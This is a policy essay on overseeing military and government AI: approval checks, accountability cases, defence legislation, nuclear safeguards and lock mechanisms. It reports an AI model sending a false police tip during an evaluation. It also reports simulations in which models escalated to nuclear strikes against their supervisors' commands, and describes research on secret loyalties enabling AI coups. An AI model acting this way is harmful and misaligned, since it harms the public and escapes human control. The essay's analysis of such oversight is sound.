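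Using software to flag uses for human review has two weaknesses. Only one flagged use in 1,250 would be a real misuse, so reviewers would spend nearly all their time dismissing false alarms and might start dismissing everything. The software would also miss four misuses a week. A random 1% check of the unflagged uses would find one of those about every 25 weeks, so the organization could take years to learn how much the software misses. The organization still needs the random check, because people who know what triggers a flag can avoid triggering one.

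An organization can also choose which uses need advance approval based on their possible consequences instead of how suspicious they look. It might require approval whenever someone uses AI to propose a target or search private citizens' records, and leave memo writing to the audit. This does not rely on software to recognize wrongdoing, but someone has to classify each kind of use correctly and notice when people start using a tool for a different purpose.

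### Signs of real approval

For the uses that do need approval, an overseer can look for four signs that the reviewers are exercising judgment.

| Sign | What the overseer should find | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Reviewers turn down some proposals | A very accurate system also gets few rejections |
| Time per decision | Hardly any approvals faster than a person could read the evidence | A long time may mean that the case sat in a queue |
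| Access to the evidence | Reviewers open the original images and reports and check their dates | Opening a file does not prove that anyone studied it |
| Power to stop | Reviewers have halted or delayed actions without being punished | There may have been nothing to stop |

A rejection rate means little unless the overseer knows how many proposals were wrong. If 2% of 1,000 proposed targets were errors, careful reviewers should reject about 20, and a record of no rejections would mean they had missed every error. Overseers can test reviewers by planting a known number of errors, as airport security does by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. If inspectors put 50 false targets into an exercise, catching 45 would show that approval is a meaningful check, while catching only ten would show that it is mostly a formality. Exercises are a better place for planted targets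 than live operations, where a fail-safe would be needed to keep them from ever reaching a weapon.

The overseer should ask for the full range of approval times, not just the average. An average of 29 minutes could include hundreds of approvals that took ten seconds each.

The Cove proposes procedures that would produce this kind of evidence. An operator would read out the recommendation, the system's confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item aloud. A second person would have to approve strikes above a set level of risk to civilians. A legal officer would ask five questions, including whether the evidence shows a lawful target "independent of the AI". The unit would review the record afterwards.

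The question about independent evidence is the most useful of the five, because a second reviewer adds little if both people rely on the same source. RUSI lists estimating collateral damage among the tasks that AI tools can perform in Maven. If the choice of target, the damage estimate and the legal assessment are all based on the same faulty database, three approvals may be no better a safeguard than one.

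In the scenario imagined in The Cove, all this happens within 90 seconds, including 30 for the lawyer. At that speed the spoken checks could easily become a formality, so the default when time runs out matters a great deal. If the strike goes ahead unless somebody objects, a doubtful reviewer has to win an argument before the time is up. Requiring approval would let the reviewer stop the strike by asking for more time.

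Civilian leaders could also set the review time for each target first and let that limit the pace. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock, spending half an hour on each of two checks per target, can approve 480 targets a day. That would have covered an average day of the Iran campaign, but less than half of the first day's targets. A commander who wanted to go faster would have to find more reviewers or ask permission to check less.

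## Establishing who answers when a use goes wrong

A commander who gets permission to check fewer targets may later have to explain why a strike hit the wrong building. Holding anyone to account for such a mistake takes four things:

- a record of what people and machines did;
- an investigator with access to the record and to the people involved;
- a named person who had a duty to prevent the failure;
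- a sanction that somebody is able and willing to impose.

In Feaver's model of shirking, the first two determine the chance of detection, and the others determine how likely and how severe punishment is. Even a perfect record deters nobody if no penalty follows. Penalties can't deter honest mistakes, but an inquiry can still find their cause, and expecting one gives people in charge a reason to take care beforehand.

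### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Suppose a strike destroys a clinic because a database still lists it as a barracks. Everyone involved can truthfully point to somebody else's part in the mistake. One analyst entered the building years ago, and another never updated the entry. A company built the software that ranked the building as a target, an official cleared the software for the network, a commander set the pace of operations, and an officer approved the strike.

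Thompson would ask whether each person's act or omission contributed to the result, whether they knew or should have known what might follow, and whether they were free to act differently. He does not accept the excuse that someone else would have done the same. He rejects blaming whoever is at the top, because that punishes people who could not have known and excuses subordinates who did. He also rejects blaming the whole organization, because that spreads responsibility so widely that no individual has to change anything.

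In *Designing Responsibility* (2014), Thompson added that organizations should make particular people responsible for looking for flaws in how they work. This suits AI well, because a fault that each user encounters once a year may be obvious only to someone who sees all the cases.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Some philosophers think AI creates a deeper problem, in which nobody is responsible at all. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning may follow rules that its makers did not write and its operator cannot predict. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that some of the harm they do is nobody's fault.

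Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that none of three candidates can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the commander did not choose the target, and the machine cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow holds that fighting a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

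People usually find someone to blame, fairly or not. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft with instruments that gave confusing information. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that accounts of the crash paid too little attention to how automation had made failure likely.

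When a strike goes wrong, the officer who approved the target from a ranked list is an obvious person to blame. A rule that a human must make the final decision guarantees that someone can be blamed, even if that person had 86 seconds to decide and no access to the original images.

### Whether command responsibility closes the gap

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that commanders should answer for the systems they choose to use. A commander might send an autonomous weapon into a town knowing that it sometimes mistakes buses for military trucks. The commander can foresee that it may hit a bus, though not which one. On this view, people are responsible for the risks they knowingly take, whereas Matthias requires control over the particular act.

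Marcus Schulzke developed a version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). Civilian and military leaders already share responsibility for what soldiers do, because they train the soldiers, equip them and limit their choices. Schulzke would divide responsibility for autonomous weapons in the same way, according to how much control each person had.

The legal doctrine of command responsibility is too narrow to support the reply. In international criminal law, commanders are liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not strictly apply when no human subordinate has committed one. American military practice is broader. Army regulations make commanders responsible for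 everything their command does or fails to do, and a service can remove a commander without proving a crime.

That is enough for accountability, but it may not close the moral gap that concerns Sparrow, because a commander could lose a post over an error no reasonable person would have foreseen. Armed forces accept some of this unfairness because it gives commanders a strong reason to look for problems early.

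The reply also assumes that the commander had a real choice. If a commander adopts a tool under pressure from Hegseth's January strategy and it fails in a way that testing would have caught, the officials who pressed for its use or waived the test should answer for much of the result. Otherwise the blame moves from someone more junior to a commander who also had little control over the failure.

### Six warheads at Minot

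The nuclear case shows how accountability works when all four elements are present. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale in Louisiana. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. Planners had changed which missiles were to go, but the crew collected a set from the old schedule.

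Several further checks should have caught the mistake. The crews that moved and loaded the missiles did not verify the warheads, and the navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which carried dummy warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It then flew to Barksdale, where it stood for about nine hours before airmen noticed the nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that the warheads were missing from storage.

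An Air Force general led an inquiry of about six weeks, which blamed declining weapons-handling standards at both bases. The Air Force removed the commander of Minot's munitions squadron soon after the flight. In October it removed three colonels: the commander of the bomb wing, the head of its maintenance group and the head of an operations group at Barksdale. Four senior non-commissioned officers also lost their positions, and 65 airmen lost their certification to work with nuclear weapons. The colonels were removed because units under their command had failed, although they had not handled the missiles themselves.

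In June 2008 Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, forced out the Air Force's civilian secretary, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. He did so partly because of the Minot incident and partly because the Air Force had discovered that it had mistakenly sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan. Gates relied on an investigation of that shipment, which described a wider decline in nuclear standards. He had also clashed with both men over fighter aircraft and drones, but he said he based his decision on the nuclear findings.

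The inquiry had advantages that an inquiry into AI use may lack. Each warhead had a number, only a limited group of people had touched the missiles, and written procedures specified what each person should have checked. The failure was also undeniable once somebody looked under the wing.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Iranian officials reported well over 100 deaths, most of them children.

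In March, The New York Times reported that an American military inquiry had preliminarily found that US forces hit the school by mistake while attacking a neighbouring naval base. The building had once been part of the base, and officers had set the target using out-of-date intelligence. The findings reached the public through unnamed officials, so they carry less weight than a published report would.

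They did not establish that AI chose or ranked the school. American forces were using the Maven software in the campaign, but officials told the newspaper that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. An old database entry could mislead an officer with or without AI. Software might have caught the mistake by comparing the entry with recent images. To settle this, an investigator would need to know what the software displayed, what data it used and what the staff did next. The department could not settle the same question for the 2024 strikes in Iraq.

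Hegseth said an officer from outside Central Command would lead the full investigation. That is a sensible safeguard, since the command would otherwise be judging its own work, but the officer would still be investigating for the department that carried out the strike. The preliminary findings did not name anyone as responsible. Thompson's questions would apply to whoever failed to update the entry, whoever checked the target and whoever decided how many targets to strike on the first day.

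### The false tip in Philadelphia

The third case is much less serious, but nobody had decided on the act. During an Anthropic evaluation in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic described the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by federal agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

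This looks like Matthias's gap, because no person chose to send the tip or knew about it at the time. Criminal law offers little help, because Pennsylvania's offence of making a false report requires someone to give false information knowingly, and no employee did. But people did choose to run the evaluation with live internet access, and they could have foreseen that a model able to fill in web forms might submit one. Anthropic can answer for that choice, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

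The gap also narrows with experience. A company might plausibly have said, before the first such incident, that it did not expect a model to contact the police. Once it had published a report about one, neither it nor a competitor that had read the report could plausibly say so.

| Need | Minot | Minab | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Numbered warheads and written procedures | Targeting data held by the military | Held by Anthropic |
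| Investigator | Air Force general, followed by outside reviews | Officer from outside the command | The company itself |
| Named person | Commanders and handlers | Nobody in the preliminary findings | Nobody, though the company took responsibility for its tests |
| Sanction | Lost posts and certifications | None announced with the preliminary findings | Public criticism |

In all three cases, the organization that made the mistake also ran the first inquiry. The Air Force at least had officers outside the units involved and a superior, Gates, who was willing to dismiss its leaders. The Philadelphia police had no such power over Anthropic and could not inspect its records, so they depended on the company to discover the tip and tell them.

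### What the 2027 defence bill would add

Congress took up several of these weaknesses in its work on the fiscal 2027 defence bill. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both chambers' versions as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. Its AI rules came largely from a Democratic bill that the Republican majority agreed to include.

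The Senate version would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would need a way to intervene or end an operation, a fail-safe that lets them take manual control, and enough monitoring data to know when to use it. The monitoring requirement protects against the moral crumple zone, because it would be unfair to blame operators for not stopping a system if nobody had shown them that it was going wrong.

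Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. In a case like Minab, a record of which entry the software used, and how old it was, could quickly show whether AI had passed on an error. A language model's logic is harder to record than its data, because the explanation it writes may not match the process that produced its answer. It would help investigators to run the same version of the model again on the same data. For that, the Pentagon would have to keep old models as new ones arrive every month.

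*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's provision in the Senate version, which is meant to keep lethal force under human authority. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. This phrase makes some human responsible but does not specify which one. The House committee's version would require identifying who authorizes, supervises and ends each use of force involving AI. That requirement is better for establishing who answers when a use goes wrong, because investigators would start with names.

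### Storing incidents and near misses

The Senate committee would also set up a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which MeriTalk attributes to the subcommittee responsible for cyber and information technology.

Collecting near-miss reports centrally is especially useful when use is dispersed. Suppose 500 units use the same tool and each has the same near miss once every two years. The near miss would look like a fluke to any one unit, but a central store would receive about 250 reports a year. Whoever ran the store could warn the other units, and a commander who ignored the warning could no longer claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

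People will report near misses only if reporting does not ruin them. American pilots therefore send their reports to NASA rather than to the regulator that can punish them, and the regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A military version could protect people who report honest mistakes while still holding commanders responsible for failing to act on the reports. If every report led to a dismissal like those after Minot, people would probably submit almost none.

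The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would place separate duties on some of the Pentagon's AI suppliers. It would cover contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. They would have to report security breaches and worrying model behaviour, including deception and "unauthorized autonomous action", that could materially affect national security or the Pentagon's work. For an acute risk to national security, they would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of defense, who would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

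This is a large improvement on voluntary disclosure, but it would probably not have helped the Philadelphia police, because a spam tip to a city police force is unlikely to count as an acute risk to national security. The 72 hours also start only when the contractor notices the problem, so a company that took two months to notice could still report on time. Contractors would need a separate duty to look for unintended actions, with a limit on how long they may leave records unchecked.

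### Which provisions survive

The Senate bill's duties on supervision, targeting records and incidents remain proposals unless the enacted law includes them. A vote to begin debating the bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed to limit debate, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It has one section on the deputy directors of the Pentagon's operational testing office and access to the office's annual reports, and another on a repository for test and evaluation. Those sections do not settle whether the Senate's duties will become law.

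### A smaller testing office with more to test

The Senate committee would assign independent testing of AI systems to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office would have to ensure that the systems function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the same office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. If the number of systems to test doubled while the budget fell by that much, the office would have a sixth as much money for each system. Congress can reject the request, but it cannot quickly replace experienced testers who have left.

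The cuts to testing affect accountability as well as safety, because test results show what a commander could have known. If testers had found that a model often mistook schools for barracks, a commander who used it without extra checks would have no excuse. If the model was never tested, the commander can honestly claim ignorance, and investigators have to ask why nobody tested it.

The testing office is useful because its director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary and does not manage the programmes the office assesses. A programme manager whom the department judges by speed has a reason to design an easy test. This weakens the reply Hegseth's defenders could make, that the armed forces and suppliers do their own testing and that a separate office adds delay.

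### How Congress and inspectors general can reach dispersed use

Congress cannot follow millions of individual decisions, but it can make the department collect information about them and withhold money until it does. The Senate bill would use this method for a different AI question, holding back 15% of the funds for one development programme until the Pentagon's AI chief briefs the armed services committees on the department's main data platform. A similar condition could require figures on how many targets reviewers reject or how many AI incidents each command reports. Withholding money puts pressure on the department's leaders but does not affect the person who made a particular error.

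Inspectors general are better placed to examine the uses themselves. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records from any part of the department and could take a random sample of AI use across many units. However, the secretary of defense can legally stop an investigation to protect national security, provided Congress learns of it. The president can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

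### What courts can do

Military courts can try a service member for neglecting a duty. This charge fits when an officer ignored a clear procedure, such as a requirement to open the original image before approving a strike, but it is poorly suited to cases where many people each contributed a little, because prosecutors must prove what each defendant did wrong.

Civilian courts rarely hear claims from people harmed by American strikes abroad. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a case brought by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998, holding that judges could not second-guess the decision to attack. The law that lets people sue the government for negligence also excludes claims arising from combat or from injuries suffered in foreign countries. Families in Minab would therefore have very little chance in an American court,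 whatever the inquiry found.

Courts deal more easily with a general policy than with one use among millions. In Anthropic's case, a judge took no more than 17 days to suspend government measures that affected the whole company. But a person must first show that a policy has harmed or will harm them, which is difficult if the policy is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate bill would ban the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States. To enforce that ban in court, those people would need a way to learn that the Pentagon had broken it.

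Responsibility can be easier to assign when AI is used privately. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It did not need to decide who had programmed the error or whether anyone could have foreseen it, because the airline had chosen to offer the chatbot to customers. The passenger also knew which company to sue, whereas someone harmed by an anonymous user of an open-weight model would first have to find that user.

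## Choosing which AI decisions to reserve for senior officials

Inquiries, compensation and dismissals all come after the harm. For a few uses of AI that is too late, so a government has to decide in advance which of them need a senior official's consent. The list must be short, because an under secretary who spent two hours a week on such decisions, at half an hour each, could make only about 200 a year.

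### Four tests applied to four uses

The harm a mistake could do, and whether anyone could undo it, help to determine whether a use of AI deserves senior officials' attention. If there are few such decisions and enough time for each, an official can make every one, but if there are many or they must be made quickly, the official can only set the rules and decide the exceptions.

| Use | Severity of a mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Time to decide | Number of cases | What to reserve |
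|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | Usually low | Yes, until someone acts on it | Hours or days | Millions | Only approval of the tool |
| Denying a benefit | High for one family | Partly | Days or weeks | Thousands or more | The system, its rules and any exceptions |
| Proposing a strike | Deaths | No | Minutes to days | Hundreds a day in a large war | The system, its limits and unusual targets |
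| Advising on nuclear launch | Possibly millions of deaths | No | Minutes | Perhaps none, ever | The launch decision and every system that informs it |

A report is as important as the decision it informs. An agency that sorts its AI uses by type of document would put a summary of a supply meeting in the same category as a summary of satellite data during a missile alert, even though a mistake in the second could start a war.

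### Benefits and the "high-impact" tier

A system that makes many medium-sized decisions can do serious harm if no senior official examines it, as happened at Michigan's unemployment agency. From 2013 to 2015, the agency used software called MiDAS and wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in 93% of them. It paid refunds, but some of the people accused had already gone bankrupt.

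MiDAS was not AI in the modern sense, but the same lesson applies to AI. A director could not have read 22,000 files, but could have required staff to test the system on 200 old cases before letting it decide alone. At a 93% error rate, that test would have produced about 186 false accusations.

Federal agencies now have rules of this kind. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers civilian uses of AI and exempts national security systems. It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, and it presumes that decisions about critical benefits qualify. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

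- test the system before deployment;
- assess its likely effects in writing;
- monitor it for poor performance and harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene;
- offer affected people human review and a chance to appeal;
- seek feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary.

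This sensibly focuses senior officials on exceptions. But the memorandum also expects chief AI officers to promote AI in their agencies, which gives them a reason to grant waivers freely. Much also depends on what counts as "a principal basis", because an agency could argue that the software only advises its caseworkers, even if they almost never disagree with it.

### Reserving the unusual strike

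Strikes are far harder to undo than benefit decisions, yet the Iran campaign averaged 342 targets a day. Two bills from June 2026 take different approaches to dividing decisions between senior officials and others.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced, would require senior officials to approve AI systems for "high-consequence" military uses, including target recommendation, autonomous weapons and cyber operations with effects outside the Defense Department's own networks. An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve such a system in writing before anyone used it in a real operation. That official would check that the department had tested the system, reviewed its legality, documented its known ways of failing and arranged to keep logs.

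This would close a gap in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which does not require senior review of software that only proposes targets. The secretary would also have to notify the armed services committees and identify the accountable decision-makers 15 days before first using a category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. However, the notice covers a whole category, so once the secretary had notified the committees about target recommendation, the department could probably bring in a far more powerful model without a new notice.

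Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. The bill defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, and requires that officer to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". An admiral running a whole campaign cannot do that for hundreds of targets a day. A less senior officer with time to look at the evidence would be a better choice.

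Another, more practical clause in Schiff's bill would require the commander's independent review before a weapon attacked targets nobody had authorized, or materially widened its set of targets or its area. Operators would handle routine cases, and the commander would review new kinds of cases. If a commander had cleared a system to strike missile launchers in one valley, it could not attack trucks, or move to the next valley, until that commander had reviewed the change.

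According to the Arms Control Association, the Democratic bill behind the Senate committee's AI rules was one by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, not either of these bills.

### Keeping the launch decision with people

Some governments reserve the decision to launch nuclear weapons for a senior official and have also ruled out leaving it to a machine. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

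The two leaders made a statement, not a treaty, and neither government can check whether the other is keeping to it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with an earlier arms control problem, in which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No similar instrument can show whether a person or a program made a decision. The statement is still useful because officials in both countries can cite it when a colleague proposes automating a launch.

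The following month Congress passed a related measure, section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The section covers more than the launch decision, but it is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban.

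The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 defence bill would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

Like the committee's other AI rules, the ban was still a proposal in early December 2026. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that only the Senate committee had approved.

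### Advice that comes before the launch decision

The Arms Control Association points out that the Senate committee's ban does not cover using AI to choose nuclear targets. Gillibrand's bill would forbid that as well. The omission matters because a president chooses from a book of prepared strikes. If software had selected the targets in each one, a human would still give the order, but the software would have shaped the options.

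A complete ban on AI in nuclear planning would rule out useful checks, such as software that might detect that a building on the target list is now a school. Gillibrand's bill forbids using AI for "the selection of targets" but would probably still allow such a check. However, the bill lists AI for nuclear targeting among the uses that a senior official may approve, then bans it outright three sections later. The ban would presumably prevail, but Congress should make that explicit.

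There is some evidence that language models give dangerous advice in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five models play the leaders of rival nations. The models could negotiate, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. Some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

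These simulations used models that are now old and told them to play national leaders, not advisers, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current model would behave as an adviser. The finding that the behaviour was rare and hard to predict is more troubling, because a president would need the advice only once and a short test beforehand would probably miss the problem.

AI could also reach the president's briefing without anyone deciding that it should. The Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors and commanders relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and integrating nuclear command and control is one of its priorities. A president would then receive information that AI had helped to assemble. Biden's 2022 nuclear policy review dealt with this better than the Senate's ban would, because it committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's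 decision as well as executing it.

Senior officials have plenty of time to review AI systems before an attack but none during one. The secretary of defense could personally approve each AI system that contributes to warnings, options or targets, and require briefers to tell the president which information came from one. Because there are so few of these systems, this would take little of the secretary's time.

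### Locks for AI modelled on nuclear ones

People can break a written rule, so researchers have looked for physical and cryptographic controls. In the simplest proposal, the developer encrypts a model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it) and divides the key so that several people must cooperate to unlock them.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several people so that a set number of them can recover it together. To let any two of three officials unlock a model, a program draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key. Each official receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line and reveal the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key, so one official alone learns nothing about it. The officials can also recover the key when one of them is absent.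 If each is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will be reachable about 97% of the time, while all three will be reachable only about 73% of the time.

Anthropic adopted a simpler version in 2025, requiring two people to authorize access to the weights of Claude Opus 4. This makes insider theft harder, but it cannot help once somebody has copied the weights without the lock. It also has no effect on how customers use the model, because the weights must be unlocked for the service to run. The two people work for the same company, so an order from its chief executive could sway both.

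Other proposals would build the lock into the chips. Hatz notes that many writers compare controlling advanced chips to controlling uranium and plutonium, since both are scarce physical inputs. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, describes how a chip could enforce rules. In a licensing scheme, a secure part of the chip would check for a signed digital licence with an expiry date, and the chip would slow down or stop if nobody renewed the licence.

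Such a lock would not affect the millions of chips already sold without one, and an owner with a laboratory could spend years trying to defeat it. Whoever stole the signing key could issue licences to anybody. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, objected in 2025 that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single weakness to attack. More fundamentally, a lock can restrict who has a lot of computing power but not what they do with it, because a chip only performs arithmetic and cannot detect whether the result is a memo or a list of targets.

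A supplier can also release its most capable models only to users it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This needs no new technology. But vetting, like a login, approves a person or company rather than a task, and a thief with a vetted user's password can still get in. The restriction also becomes much less useful once someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things.

### Whether rivals could share a lock

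A lock that only one country uses leaves everybody exposed to mistakes and misuse in other countries. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines how the United States handled this problem with permissive action links. In the early 1960s American officials publicly described the idea of the locks, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of it. After the Cold War the United States helped Russia secure its weapons, but it did not give China the help with locks that Chinese specialists wanted.

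According to Hatz's summary, Ding attributes the difference to how complicated the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A simple safeguard can spread as an idea, but engineers from both countries have to work together on a complicated one, and each side risks exposing secrets about its weapons. Ding applies this to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI".

By that reasoning, the two-person rule for model weights should be easy to share. An American official could explain it quickly, and Chinese engineers could build their own version without showing it to anyone. Chip locks look much harder to share, because a government would have to inspect the design to be sure that a rival's lock had no backdoor. Ding's cases are few and all nuclear. Both superpowers wanted to stop their own officers from firing without permission, so each gained from a lock even if the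 other never adopted it. AI may lack that incentive, because a lock that slows a country's AI development doesn't offer it a similar benefit.

### Permission to start and power to stop

A nuclear missile cannot be launched without permission or stopped after launch. By contrast, hardly anyone asks permission to start using common AI tools, but an organization that runs a model on its own computers can suspend one function, one office or the whole service within minutes.

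For most software, only the power to stop is feasible, because permission to start would require someone to read requests in advance. How much the power to stop achieves depends on how soon somebody notices a problem. Suppose a benefits system decides 2,000 claims a day and wrongly denies 1% of them. It will have made 100 wrong denials if staff suspend it after five days, and 2,000 if they take 100 days. For a strike, noticing after the first mistake is already too late, so the safeguard has to be permission to start.

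Gillibrand's bill would require that the people accountable for a high-consequence system have the "authority and practical ability" to pause or end its use. A commander whose staff can no longer plan without a system has the authority to switch it off but not the practical ability. The bill would also require fallback procedures, which a unit could test by switching the system off for a day during an exercise.

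Somebody must also decide what a weapon does when nobody can reach it. Eisenhower's instructions let commanders use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with the president. Schiff's bill would set the opposite default, so an uncrewed weapon that lost contact could not choose new targets for itself. That is safer, but an enemy could then keep the weapon from attacking new targets by jamming its radio. Nuclear weapons pose the same conflict between "always" and "never". The Pentagon will probably resist this clause because of the jamming risk.

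Each organization running an open-weight model can stop its own copies, but no one can stop them all. Even with hosted models, who gets to shut them down is a political question. Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires agencies to make sure that suppliers cannot disable AI that American forces depend on. An official inside the government must therefore hold that power, but the memorandum does not name one.

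### The case for centralizing and the danger of a coup

The best argument for central approval is that some harms are visible only to someone who oversees the whole project. A thousand analysts who each match two databases can together build a system of mass surveillance, though each may see nothing wrong with their own part. A senior official who must approve the whole project can recognize the surveillance and stop it everywhere by refusing. If the official approves it, investigators will later know whom to question.

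Central approval also delays useful work, which can do harm. A hospital waiting for permission to use a good diagnostic tool treats some patients worse in the meantime. If officials reserve too many decisions, they will either hold up work or approve requests without reading them. A rule that applies only within government does nothing about a criminal running an open-weight model on a private computer.

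A more serious objection is that centralizing could give very few people control of a decisive tool. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, argues that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. The paper describes three ways this could happen: leaders might openly deploy AI that is loyal to them personally, someone might build a secret loyalty into a system that others trust, or a small group might have sole access to the most powerful models.

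The argument is a forecast that depends on AI replacing a great many people, including armed ones. But it shows a real weakness in copying nuclear control. Sole authority over nuclear weapons is already dangerous when officers must carry out the order. If obedient AI carried out orders instead, there might be nobody to call a conference, ask for reasons or stall.

Some AI decisions can still be reserved for senior officials. Requiring an official's consent before anyone uses a system adds a person who can refuse, whereas letting only that official use it removes people who could. Davidson and colleagues want firm rules on how governments and companies may use powerful AI, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several institutions rather than one. For the most dangerous uses, a government could require consent from people who do not share a boss, such as a minister and a judge. That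 would be slower, but the delay is worth accepting for domestic surveillance or the use of AI by police and troops at home.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that restricting access to AI is the right aim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that keeping capable models in few hands is hard to enforce and makes society brittle, because a single leak or a rival's release would end the restriction and nobody would be ready. They argue that it also reduces competition and leaves fewer people able to study the technology's faults.

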